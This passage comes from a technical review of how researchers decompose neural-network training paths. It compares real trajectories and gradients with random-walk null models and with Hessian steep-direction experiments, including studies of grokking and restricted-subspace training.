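Weight decay's pull towards zero doesn't depend on the current error. With Xu's settings, it removes 0.1% of each weight per step, which would shrink the weights by 39% over 500 steps if the gradient didn't oppose it. Because the weights change slowly, the pull keeps nearly the same direction from one update to the next, and a trajectory decomposition favours movement in a consistent direction.

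When a network trains on several tasks, their gradients are added before the optimizer uses them, so opposing parts cancel. Suppose two tasks have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). In each gradient, 90% of the squared length lies along the second coordinate, but their sum, (2, 0), has no component there. Decomposing the sum would recover only the small part the tasks share, while decomposing each task's gradients separately would recover that task's strongest direction.

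Xu's comparison doesn't show how much each of these four causes contributes, because changing from updates to per-task gradients removes all of them at once. Decomposing the gradient of the four tasks' combined loss would help to separate them, because it would remove the optimizer's effects but keep the cancellation between tasks.

### Why a high gradient score is partly built in

Much of the effect in the single-task scores follows from the definitions, so the scores are weaker evidence that gradients reveal features than they appear. The gradient depends on how the outputs respond to the weights, and the centroids depend on how the outputs respond to the inputs. By the chain rule, both calculations use many of the same derivatives inside the network. Weights with a large effect on the outputs therefore tend to have a large effect on the centroids too.

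An extreme case shows how this can happen without any learning. Suppose a model has 100 weights but its output is w1·x, so the other 99 do nothing. The probe, the slope of the output with respect to x, is w1. The gradient points entirely along w1, while a random direction has on average only 1% of its squared length there. The squared change in the probe is therefore 100 times as large along the gradient as the average along a random direction, even if the model is untrained and the labels are meaningless.

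Xu's own checks support the same conclusion. For addition, a single gradient with no window scored as high as 648. The leading direction's peak score fell to 212 with a window of 20 and to 140 with a window of 40. The decomposition therefore didn't create the high score, and Xu describes the single-gradient result as nearly tautological. A single gradient already scored 20 before training. The later rise to more than 600 may reflect something the network learned, but the score alone doesn't distinguish that from the built-in effect.

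Xu regards the four-task experiment as the more important result, because using a window helps separate each task's persistent gradient from the noise of a single checkpoint. The scores of 20 to 45 still come from comparing gradients with a probe that shares their derivatives, so they aren't independent evidence that the directions represent features. The failure of the updates is more informative, because the network learned all four tasks even though the strongest directions in its updates showed no sign of the features the probe was measuring.

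One alternative uses a single checkpoint instead of a window, so there is no window length to choose. Xu calculated a separate gradient at that checkpoint for each of 512 examples, subtracted their average, and decomposed the result. After grokking, the three leading directions had an average score of about 430, and the first was far from parallel to the average gradient. However, storing 512 gradients for a model with a billion weights would take about two terabytes.

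The correction concerns where the directions point, not when the gaps between them change, so a gap in the updates could still mark a stage of training even if its directions miss the features. The switch from gradient to weight decay at grokking suggests this. Xu didn't repeat the TinyStories and GPT-2 experiments with gradients, so we don't know whether the gradients would show the same rise, plateau and collapse. In a separate training test, restricting the attention updates to three random directions sped up grokking about as much as restricting them to the three strongest gradient directions. Extending the per-task method to language models requires deciding what counts as a task, which is simple for four arithmetic operations but much harder for a large collection of web pages.

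## The view that any long training path looks concentrated

A large energy share is informative only if it exceeds what the same calculation would give for a process with no learning, called a null model. The noise threshold that failed for Xu's updates came from one null model, independent noise of equal size in every weight. For displacements, the simplest null model is a random walk, in which each step has a random direction unrelated to the earlier ones.

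When a random walk through millions of dimensions is split into directions, most of its energy falls in one direction rather than being spread thinly over all of them, and the weights appear to move smoothly along that direction. A dominant, steadily growing direction in a trained network therefore may not be a sign of learning.

### Why random steps add up to a leading direction

Take three updates of length 1, all at right angles to each other. A decomposition of the updates gives three equal strengths, each with 33% of the energy. Now decompose the three displacements instead. The inner product of two displacements is the number of updates they have in common, so the Gram matrix is:

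| | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After update 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After update 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Its eigenvalues are about 5.05, 0.64 and 0.31, so the energy shares are 84%, 11% and 5%. The displacements have a preferred direction even though the updates don't, because each displacement is the sum of all the updates up to that point.

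The example carries over to long random walks because random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular. The positions after s steps and t steps have their first min(s, t) steps in common, so the corresponding entry of the Gram matrix is min(s, t).

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out the consequences for ordinary PCA, which subtracts the average position. They write the walk as SX = R, where the rows of X are positions, the rows of R are steps, and S subtracts from each position the one before it. The Gram matrix is then

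XXᵀ = S⁻¹ R Rᵀ S⁻ᵀ

When there are many more dimensions than steps, RRᵀ becomes the identity matrix (up to scale), and what remains is (SᵀS)⁻¹. Apart from one corner, SᵀS has 2 on its diagonal and −1 on either side, so it compares each moment with its two neighbours. The patterns over time that such a matrix only stretches are waves. For a walk of n steps, it stretches the wave cos(πkt/n) by 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], which is about π²k²/n² when k is small. The inverse matrix therefore gives that wave an energy of about n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the sum over all k, and using 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, gives the energy share of direction k:

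6/(π²k²)

The first three directions hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the energy, and the first twelve hold 95%. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula. The result holds even if the steps are larger in some dimensions than in others, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

The coefficients are the cosine waves. Along the leading direction, the walk moves smoothly from one extreme to the other, and along the second it goes out and comes back. Plotting the second coefficient against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, and the turning point falls halfway through the walk. In a plot of a training run, a reader could easily mistake this bend for the boundary between two stages of learning.

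Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein built on an argument about influenza that Moore and Ahmed made in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017). Other researchers had found that a map with five or fewer dimensions could reproduce measured differences between strains of the virus. Moore and Ahmed showed that a random walk in 100 dimensions would look just as simple, and argued that the virus was probably moving through at least ten dimensions.

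Economists have the same problem with quantities that drift over time. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, proved that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in such data even when the series have no common cause. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) describes an early example from the economist Uhlig, who generated unrelated artificial series that were about as persistent as the 245 quarterly economic series in an existing study. Factors from the artificial and real data explained such similar amounts of variation that Uhlig at first suspected a coding error.

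Variance can look concentrated in a few components even when only some of the series are random walks. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), half of 100 unrelated series were random walks and half were pure noise. With 100 observations, the first three components seemed to account for 38% of the variance.

### Real training compared with a random walk

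The gradient in training has a consistent part as well as noise, so training is not a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore examined random walks that are more like training.

If every step includes the same small drift, the leading direction of a long walk aligns with the drift, and the remaining directions behave like those of a walk without it. Momentum makes neighbouring steps similar, which increases the concentration in short walks but does not change the shares in very long ones.

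A pull towards a minimum has a larger effect. Suppose each step first moves the weights a fraction α of the way back to the minimum, then adds noise. If the weights start near the minimum, they wander freely for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, until the pull balances the noise. After that, they stay at a nearly constant distance from the minimum, and the strengths of the leading directions become more equal. With α = 0.01, this wandering lasts about 50 steps, and the final distance is about seven times the length of a step.

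Real loss functions curve more sharply in some directions than in others. The weights soon stop spreading in the sharply curved directions but keep drifting in the flat ones, which come to dominate the decomposition. A direction can therefore be strong because moving along it hardly changes the loss, which suggests it matters little for learning.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these cases with two real models. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The other was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, trained on the much larger ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They recorded every step in three stretches of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training. For ResNet-50, they first reduced the weights to 30,000 numbers, each a random mixture of the original weights.

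The linear model's path was at first more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, all its strengths except the first had flattened, as they would for a random walk held near a minimum. ResNet-50 looked more like a free random walk throughout. Its energy shares generally followed the formula, except that the leading direction was stronger than expected by chance, particularly at the end. Most of its spectrum resembled that of a random walk even though the network had learned enough to reach 71.5% accuracy on held-out images.

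The excess in the leading direction is evidence of a consistent drift, but it doesn't show what caused it. The spectrum as a whole can't separate learning from noise. Over the full course of training, both models' paths also resembled a random walk whose steps shrink with time.

### The same calculation for displacements from the start

Wei and colleagues and Xu don't subtract the average, so the 61% figure is the wrong comparison for their results. A short calculation gives the right one. If time runs from 0 to 1, the coefficient curves e(t) of an uncentred random walk must satisfy

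λ e(t) = ∫₀¹ min(s, t) e(s) ds

Differentiating twice gives λe″ = −e. The equation also requires e(0) = 0 and e′(1) = 0, so the solutions are e(t) = sin((2k − 1)πt/2), with eigenvalues λ_k = 4/(π²(2k − 1)²). *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) gives the same eigenvalues in explaining how random walks produce spurious correlations. They add up to 1/2, so the energy share of direction k is

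8/(π²(2k − 1)²)

| | Average subtracted | Displacements from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of direction 1 | 61% | 81% |
| Share of direction 2 | 15% | 9% |
| Share of direction 3 | 7% | 3% |
| Leading coefficient over time | Half a cosine wave | Quarter of a sine wave |
| R² of a straight line fitted to it | 0.985 | 0.96 |

The last row shows why a high R² is weak evidence of steady learning. A quarter of a sine wave rises from zero and levels off, yet a straight line accounts for 96% of its variation. Half a cosine wave is S-shaped, and a line fits it even better.

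Measurements from real training are close to these values. The last two rows of the next table use displacements that Xu rescaled to equal length. For a random walk, this rescaling changes the inner products to min(s, t)/√(st) and the shares to 4/j_k², where j_k is the k-th zero of the Bessel function J₀.

| Measurement | Reported | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: R² of the leading coefficient | Above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
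| Wei and colleagues: leading direction's share of the five strongest, in one matrix | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Xu: leading share, all blocks together | 79% | 81% |
| Xu: leading share, rescaled | 71–72% | 69% |
| Xu: share of direction 2, rescaled | 12% | 13% |

None of these shares is clearly larger than chance would give. Xu calls the path "overwhelmingly one-dimensional" because the leading share is 78 to 81% in every transformer block, but a random walk through 25 million dimensions would have the same share.

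The R² values of Wei and colleagues do exceed the random walk's, and the difference is larger than it looks, since a value of 0.98 leaves half as much variation unexplained as 0.96. Adding a steady drift to the walk straightens the leading coefficient's path, and R² reaches 0.98 when the drift supplies about 30% of the squared distance travelled by the end. These R² values are therefore consistent with a path whose squared distance still comes mostly from random movement. This simple mixture doesn't fit everything, since it would raise the leading direction's share of the five strongest to about 88%, above the 81.4% in the one matrix reported.

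A share that matches the chance value doesn't prove that Xu's model moved at random either, because the coefficients can still show a path that isn't a random walk. A random walk's leading coefficient rises at a nearly constant rate at first and never reverses. The leading coefficient in Xu's model grew roughly with the square of time over the first 2,000 steps, then slowed, and reversed after step 6,000.

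The same null model also affects how to interpret another of Xu's measurements. Early in training, updates over 200 steps had a cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.32 with the leading direction of the whole run, which Xu compares with a noise floor of about 0.01. But the leading direction is computed from those updates, so some similarity is guaranteed. In a random walk of n equal updates, update j has a similarity of √(2/n) cos(πj/2n) with the leading direction. With 50 updates, this falls from 0.20 to zero over the run, so a random walk accounts for most of the apparent 20- to 30-fold excess. The direction of movement is better evidence, because Xu's later updates pointed against the earlier ones along this line, whereas a random walk's would all point the same way.

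For reinforcement learning, the strongest reply to the random-walk objection is that RELEX predicted later models that worked. In a random walk, later steps are independent of earlier ones, so extending the early direction would not be expected to raise accuracy to the level of full training. The early direction must have contained some useful drift. The energy share is not evidence of this drift, because it would be about the same for a path with a little useful drift as for one with none.

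A direct test would compare the early direction with only the later movement. For a random walk observed for 75 of its 500 steps, the leading direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the total displacement at step 500, but only because that displacement includes the first 75 steps. Its similarity with the movement between steps 75 and 500 is about zero. In a real run, a clearly positive similarity with the later movement would show persistence without the need to measure accuracy.

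### Steps that have not been added together

The random-walk spectrum comes from adding steps together, so it doesn't apply to a stack of separate updates or gradients. If these are independent and equally long, their directions have nearly equal strengths, which is the assumption behind the noise threshold. For example, 400 rows of independent noise in 100,000 weights have strengths that differ by only about 13% from largest to smallest.

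An informal experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows how hard it is to interpret a departure from this flat spectrum. The experimenter trained a basic network for about 2,000 steps and saved the gradient at each step. Decomposing all the gradients together crashed the computer, so the experimenter decomposed random samples of 400, without centring them, and counted the strengths that were at least 10% of the largest. Over ten repetitions, the count averaged 92.5, with a standard deviation of 11.6.

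The experimenter described this count as about 4.6% of the 2,000 expected "if there was nothing interesting going on". But a sample of 400 gradients has at most 400 nonzero strengths, so the count should be compared with 400, which makes it 23%. The count would also have been about 40 with a cutoff of 15% and about 200 with a cutoff of 5%, so the experiment doesn't support any particular number of important directions.

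One reader of the experiment also asked whether the average had been subtracted, because otherwise the first direction might be little more than the average. The reader was thinking of weights, but an average gradient can dominate in the same way. Another reader pointed out that shrinking steps can produce a steep spectrum. Suppose that 1,000 updates are all perpendicular and that update n has length 1/n. Their strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so only ten pass the 10% cutoff, even though the updates point in 1,000 different directions. The first three hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the energy, almost exactly the shares in a centred random walk, but here the shrinking steps are the cause.

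Another suggestion from the discussion was to compare the result with the strengths of random matrices. This is a better baseline than counting nonzero strengths, but a random matrix with entries of equal size would not account for the effect of shrinking steps, so each random row should have the same length as the gradient it replaces.

One reader applied the 10% cutoff to 400 saved copies of a grokking network's weights and found only five strengths above it. The accumulation of training steps could explain this low count, even though it seems far more striking than 92. The strengths of a random walk measured from its start fall as 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 and 1/11, so exactly five are above the cutoff. The match is only suggestive because the saved weights include their starting values, while the random walk's displacements leave them out.

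### Drift that comes from the optimizer

Even when a leading direction clearly exceeds chance, the optimizer may have helped create it. AdamW can turn a path dominated by noise into one dominated by drift. Suppose one weight has gradients of size 10 with random signs, while another has a steady gradient of 0.1. After 100 plain gradient steps, the noisy weight has typically moved ten times as far as the steady one and holds 99% of the energy. AdamW rescales the steps so that both weights move about the same distance each time. The noisy weight's steps mostly cancel while the steady weight's steps add up, so after 100 steps the steady weight holds 99% of the energy.

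The steady gradient still comes from the data, so this mechanism amplifies drift but doesn't create it. But it does make the leading direction reflect how consistent the gradients are, rather than how large they are or how much they reduce the loss.

Xu tested the mechanism by varying β2, which sets how long past squared gradients affect AdamW's running average. The model was the 51-million-parameter transformer described earlier, trained simultaneously to predict stories and to recall values paired with codewords.

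| β2 | Leading share, rescaled displacements | Leading share, raw displacements | Best accuracy on the recall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68.8% | 83.1% | 95.1% |
| 0.95 | 68.3% | 82.5% | 93.9% |
| 0.90 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 0.80 | 63.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| 0 | 52.5% | 81.3% | 0.5% |

Xu concludes that AdamW's scaling produces the concentration. The rescaled share falls as β2 falls, but the raw share barely changes, and at zero it is back at the random-walk value. The last row is also hard to use because, with β2 = 0, AdamW's standard formula divides the averaged gradient by the latest gradient alone, which can be almost zero, so some steps become enormous. The total displacement was about 1,300 times larger than with β2 = 0.99, and the model failed the recall task. Between 0.99 and 0.80, where training still worked, the effect was only five percentage points.

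Xu also replaced AdamW with SGD, which takes plain gradient steps with or without momentum. Xu writes in the abstract that this "eliminates this structure", but the SGD paths were more concentrated because movement outside the leading direction disappeared. Between steps 600 and 2,000, that direction held 61.5% of the energy with AdamW and 100% with SGD.

Weight decay probably explains the straight SGD paths, because shrinking all the weights in proportion moves them along a single line, whatever the data. If the 25 million weights that Xu analysed started with GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02, the vector they form had an initial length of about 100. With Xu's settings, weight decay alone would have moved them by about 40 over this period without momentum and about 55 with it, close to the measured 40.2 and 54.2. By step 2,000, the weights in the momentum run would have been close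 to zero, which fits their movement of only 0.26 over the next 400 steps.

The SGD runs had also learned little, with a final loss of 5.1 at best compared with 1.6 for AdamW, so they can't show whether successful training needs AdamW to produce a leading direction. They do clearly show that a direction can hold all the energy but reflect almost no learning. A fairer comparison would turn off weight decay, or tune it separately for each optimizer, and give SGD a learning rate that lets it reach a similar loss.

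### Structure that comes from the inputs

The inputs alone can restrict the directions in which training changes the weights. A layer's gradient is a sum of outer products δxᵀ, so if a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for the weights attached to it is always zero. Pixels that nearly always change together have a similar effect, since the gradient can hardly adjust their weights independently. These restrictions apply equally to images with random labels.

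A 2024 experiment measured such structure differently, by calculating how each trained weight would change if the starting weights changed slightly. It then computed the singular values of the matrix of these sensitivities, called the training Jacobian. A singular value of 1 means that training preserves the size of a small change in the starting weights, a larger value means that training amplifies it, and a smaller value means that training damps it.

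Most of the values were extremely close to 1. Small changes along the corresponding directions passed through training almost untouched. They had almost no effect on the network's outputs for data like the training data, but they affected outputs for very different data. Training strongly amplified changes in some of the remaining directions and damped them in others. This division depended on the input data but was largely independent of the labels. The unaffected directions overlapped substantially between runs with different seeds.

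The training Jacobian describes only small changes around one starting point, and it doesn't decompose a training path. But it gives a reason to expect training to be active in a limited set of directions even when the labels are meaningless. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule this out, because every run uses the same inputs.

The labels still affect other measurements. Yunis's networks ended with more concentrated weights when trained on correct labels than on random ones. The two findings are compatible if the inputs largely determine which directions the weights can usefully move in and the labels influence how far they move in each.

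### Which null model suits which measurement

A null model should go through the same calculation as the real data, including any centring or rescaling. The shares below assume many steps of equal size in a space with far more dimensions than steps.

| Measurement | Null model | Energy shares without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Displacements from the start | Random walk | 81%, 9%, 3% |
| Displacements, average subtracted | Random walk, centred | 61%, 15%, 7% |
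| Displacements rescaled to equal length | Random walk, rescaled | 69%, 13%, 5% |
| Displacements late in training | Random walk pulled towards a minimum | Flatter than the free walk |
| Separate updates or gradients | Unrelated directions with the observed lengths | In proportion to squared length |
| One layer's ΔW at one moment | Random matrix of the same shape | About 0.1% for the strongest piece of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix |

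Real steps rarely have equal size, so a better comparison uses the run's own updates. Randomly flipping the signs of the saved updates and adding them up again gives a path with the same step lengths and uneven noise across weights, but no consistent drift. If the real displacements have a much larger leading share than many paths made this way, the drift is unlikely to be due to chance. Flipping signs can't test whether the updates themselves are concentrated, because it leaves the strength of each direction in them unchanged.

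Shuffling the order of the updates can test claims about stages. Every shuffled path contains the same updates as the real one and ends at the same point, so a change in the coefficients that appears equally often after shuffling is not evidence of when the network learned.

Moore and Ahmed solved this by finding the directions in the first half of a path and measuring how much of the movement in the second half those directions account for. In a simulated walk through 100 equal dimensions, the leading direction's advantage largely vanished. In another walk, where 14 of the dimensions had steps ten times as large, the test recovered the difference. A random walk through millions of dimensions would almost certainly fail this test, but a training path that kept its leading direction in the second half would pass.

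The random-walk objection doesn't apply to the matrix decompositions of Cai and colleagues. Adding up random matrices with independent entries gives another random matrix whose strengths are no more concentrated, so the leading piece in their reinforcement learning run still far exceeds chance. But independent entries are too weak a baseline, because any strong pattern in the layer's inputs carries over into the outer products in the gradient. Training the same model on the same questions with random rewards would be a better baseline, because it would keep the inputs, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, and remove only the information about which answers were right.

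## Whether the strongest directions do the learning

Weights can move much further along one direction than chance predicts without that movement lowering the loss. Measuring the movement more precisely can't show whether it lowers the loss, so researchers alter the movement and observe the effect on training. They keep only the strong directions, remove them, or replace them with the same number of random ones.

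| Test | If the network still learns | If it stops learning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strong directions | They are enough, but other directions might be too | Learning needs something outside them |
| Remove the strong directions | Learning can do without them, though an ordinary run may still use them | Learning needs them, unless the removal did some other damage |
| Keep random directions instead | The choice of directions matters little | If the strong directions worked, they have something that random ones lack |

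The rank-1 models from reinforcement learning passed a test that kept the strong directions, but such a test can't by itself show whether those directions matter or whether almost any would do. The timing of a direction's removal also matters, because a network can adapt to the loss only while it is still training.

### The gradient and the steepest curvature

The argument began with a claim about curvature. The Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Moving a short distance d along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ changes the slope in that direction by λd. The slope therefore changes quickly where the eigenvalue is large, as it does across a valley with steep walls, and hardly changes where the eigenvalue is near zero. These directions come from the shape of the loss at one point, not from a decomposition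 of weight changes.

When a network sorts its inputs into k classes, the Hessian typically has about k eigenvalues that are far larger than the rest. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the k corresponding eigenvectors. The share started small and soon rose close to 1. In one of their networks, which had about 90,000 weights and ten classes, almost the whole gradient ended up in ten directions.

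The individual steep directions sometimes rotated quickly, but after roughly 100 steps the subspace they span changed little. A subspace could look stable just because the weights had hardly moved. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) therefore divides the change in the subspace by the size of the weight change, and still finds that the subspace is stable in standard training settings.

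Finding the steep directions takes a lot of computation, so for a wider range of networks Gur-Ari and colleagues used a faster proxy, the cosine similarity between the gradient g and Hg, its product with the Hessian. They estimated that this similarity would be about 0.87 for a typical vector lying entirely within the steep directions and close to zero for a random vector. For image classifiers trained on correct labels, it was between 0.89 and 0.97. For classifiers trained on random labels, it was still 0.86 on both handwritten digits and photographs.

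The 0.86 is about what one would expect if the share of the gradient in the steep directions were close to 1, though it is not that share itself. A network memorizing meaningless labels thus has nearly the same alignment as one learning to recognize digits, so alignment can't be a sign that the network is learning something general. The aligned movement could still be what lowers the training loss.

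Gur-Ari and colleagues had a simple reason to think that learning happens mostly in the steep directions. For a small learning rate η, a gradient step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of that squared length comes from the steep directions, a step that uses only those directions should lower the loss by nearly as much. A network should then be able to train on the steep directions alone.

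The alignment itself is well established. *High-dimensional SGD aligns with emerging outlier eigenspaces* proves it for networks with one or two layers on two simple classification tasks. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses the gradient from a small random batch of examples.) The proof covers the direction of the training path, but not what would happen to the loss if training were restricted to the directions the path aligns with.

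### Training inside and outside the steep directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the prediction in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, and it failed. They trained three small networks: a perceptron on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The number of steep directions equalled the number of classes, which was ten for the image networks and two for the transformer.

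Song and colleagues began each run with ordinary SGD in batches of 50. They waited until the steep part of the gradient averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, or about 90% of its squared length. They then continued the run in three ways: with ordinary steps, with only the steep part of each step, and with only the remainder. They recomputed the steep directions at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain the outcome.

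Keeping only the steep part of each step stopped the loss from falling, and in the long run the loss slowly rose. Keeping only the remainder reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, even though this removed most of each step. Song and colleagues report accuracy at the switch for two networks, and both still had plenty to learn, since the convolutional network was right on 53% of its training images and the transformer on 69% of its sentences. Keeping only the steep part also failed with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8.

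Noise from random batches caused the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched the perceptron from SGD to the gradient of the full training set, the alignment immediately dropped almost to zero, and it returned as soon as they switched back. Yet runs with and without the noise followed nearly the same path, so the weights could reach much the same place whether or not the gradient pointed along the steep directions.

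Other experiments also indicate that progress comes mostly from outside these directions. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), several copies of a network train separately and periodically average their weights. Keeping only the steep part of the averaged movement made the loss stall or diverge. *BSFA* (2025) rescales both parts of the step instead of deleting one. Rescaling the steep part barely affected how fast the network learned, while rescaling the remainder had a marked effect.

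However, the steep directions still matter. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeats the removal test and also tries leaving out the steep part from the first step. At larger learning rates, the loss then often diverged early. Removing the steep directions seems safe mainly after a period of ordinary training that includes them.

### A valley with one steep axis

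Song and colleagues explain their result with a model that has only two weights, x and y, and the loss L = ½(1000x² + y²). The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so the loss forms a narrow valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently along y towards the minimum at (0, 0). To imitate random batches, they randomly choose either L + 100xy or L − 100xy for each step, which average to L. The learning rate is 0.0001.

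Suppose the weights have reached (0.01, 0.5), close to the valley floor. The full gradient is (10, 0.5), so the steep axis has 99.75% of its energy. A step with the full gradient would move x from 0.01 to 0.009 and lower the steep part of the loss, 500x², from 0.050 to 0.041. But the random choice adds 50 to the gradient along x or subtracts 50 from it, so x moves to 0.004 or 0.014. The steep part of the loss becomes 0.008 or 0.098. The average is 0.053, slightly more than the 0.050 before the step.

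The weights keep jumping from one side of the valley to the other, and the large steps along x make no lasting progress. Each step along y lowers the loss by only about 0.000025, but these gains add up. The three ways of continuing from (0.01, 0.5), where the loss is 0.175, give roughly these results.

| Movement allowed | y after 20,000 steps | Average loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both axes | 0.07 | 0.0035 |
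| Only the steep axis, x | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Only the shallow axis, y | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The argument from gradient size goes wrong because it treats each step in isolation. A noiseless step along x lowers the loss, but movement along x can lower it by at most 0.05 in total, and the noise keeps undoing that gain.

The model explains less well why removing movement along the steep directions doesn't hurt training. With movement only along y, x stays at 0.01 and keeps adding 0.05 to the loss, whereas in ordinary SGD the jumps along x shrink as y shrinks. Removal did no comparable harm in Song and colleagues' networks, so a real network must differ from this valley in some way, perhaps because its steep directions turn as the weights move.

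Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, extend the analysis to quadratic losses with many dimensions. They prove that if the curvatures differ enough, then for a range of learning rates, steps confined to the steep directions raise the loss on average and steps confined to the shallow ones lower it. At (0.01, 0.5) in the two-weight model, that range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4, and Song and colleagues' value of 0.0001 is just inside it.

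Decomposing the same path in different ways can also reverse the ranking of the two axes. In a trajectory decomposition of single-step updates from (0.01, 0.5) onwards, the steep axis has more than 99.9% of the energy. Its share falls to about 72% with checkpoints 200 steps apart and about 10% with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, because the jumps along the steep axis cancel while progress along the shallow axis accumulates. In displacements over the whole 20,000 steps, the shallow axis has more than 99% of the energy.

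Song and colleagues likewise note that a PCA of the weights along the path would find a direction close to y. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence against judging a direction's importance from the gradient or from single steps, but they aren't direct evidence against decomposing displacements along the trajectory.

This bouncing also happens without noise. With the full gradient, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature along x. If ηλ is just below 2, the multiplier is close to −1, so x changes sign at each step and shrinks very little. Networks trained with large learning rates tend to reach this point, which researchers call the edge of stability. Song and colleagues found strong alignment there too. As before, the network stopped learning when they kept only the steep part of each update, and learned as well as usual when they removed that part.

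Most large models train with momentum and Adam, which weaken the alignment. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate, which is the distance each step moves against a given part of the gradient, divided by that part's size. For plain gradient descent, it equals the ordinary learning rate everywhere. In the film-review transformer trained with Adam and momentum, it averaged 0.0004 along the steep directions and 2.66 outside them. Averaging successive gradients would have this effect, because it cancels the bouncing. Even with Adam, keeping only the steep part of each step stopped the loss from falling.

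### Ranking curvature directions by gradient energy

*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (AliAhmad and Shukla, 2026) proposes ranking the Hessian's eigenvectors by gradient energy, which might work better than ranking them by curvature if large curvature is a poor guide to where learning happens. Each eigenvector v scores (g·v)²/‖g‖², its share of the energy of the gradient g. At every step, the method keeps the smallest set of eigenvectors whose scores add up to a chosen threshold, such as 95% or 99%, regardless of their curvature.

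They trained networks to satisfy equations from physics. For a wave equation, they used a network with 1,981 weights and took 10,000 full-gradient steps. Some runs used a fixed step length, while others used a line search, which tries different lengths until one lowers the loss enough. The table gives the error of the learned solution relative to the true one.

| Step length | All directions | 99% of gradient energy | 95% of gradient energy |
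|---|---|---|---|
| Line search (backtracking) | 15.8% | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| Line search (Wolfe) | 15.7% | 16.7% | 18.1% |
| Fixed | 23.3% | 30.7% | 30.9% |

With a line search, restricted training has errors 6 to 7% larger than full training at the 99% threshold and 15 to 21% larger at 95%. AliAhmad and Shukla say that the two match, which is nearly true at 99% but not at 95%. With a fixed step length, the restricted run made little progress after a spike in the loss near step 5,000, when the selection had collapsed to one or a few of the steepest directions.

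The two-weight valley shows why this happens. At (0.01, 0.5), the steep axis, x, has 99.75% of the gradient's energy, so thresholds of 95% and 99% both keep only x, and that choice stops learning. A line search finds the step length that takes x to zero, after which the gradient points along y and the selection switches to y. If the step length is fixed and x keeps bouncing, the selection can stay on x indefinitely. Ranking by gradient energy therefore doesn't solve the problem that Song and colleagues identified unless something else stops the bouncing.

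Discarding directions can also slow training. On another equation, AliAhmad and Shukla used the Gauss–Newton method, which uses curvature to choose each step. A median of 10 to 16 directions was enough to reach solution errors similar to those of the unrestricted method with a line search. But the training loss took 1,300 to 2,600 steps to fall below a set level, compared with 50 to 70 without the restriction. All these results come from single runs. The selection also changes at every step, so a run that uses 16 directions at a time may use many more in total.

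Different ways of computing the directions can lead to opposite conclusions about which ones are unimportant. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* tests training confined to fixed subspaces, which it defines by how training changes small differences in the starting weights. About 300 of the directions in which training shrinks those differences were enough for effective learning, as were about 1,000 of those in which it amplifies them. Training confined to the remaining directions, called the "bulk", failed unless it had about 4,000 of them. Song and colleagues found that learning happened in the bulk, but they defined the bulk using the Hessian.

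### Grokking with three directions

The Hessian experiments don't include the comparison with random directions. Xu included it in a grokking experiment on a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. At each step, Xu took the three strongest directions from a trajectory decomposition of recent gradients of the attention weights. In one version, Xu kept only those directions in the attention gradient, and in another, Xu removed them. Two further versions used three random directions instead, redrawn at every step. All the other weights trained normally.

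| Change to the attention gradient | Average step at which the network grokked | Speed relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,358 | 1.00 |
| Keep three measured directions | 1,525 | 2.20 |
| Keep three random directions | 1,425 | 2.36 |
| Remove three measured directions | 3,300 | 1.02 |
| Remove three random directions | 3,358 | 1.00 |

The averages are over three seeds, and grokking means reaching 98% test accuracy. The small advantage of the random directions is within the variation between seeds. The random control therefore shows that the 2.2 times speedup from the measured directions is not good evidence that the decomposition found the directions that matter. The removal test shows that the network can grok without the measured directions.

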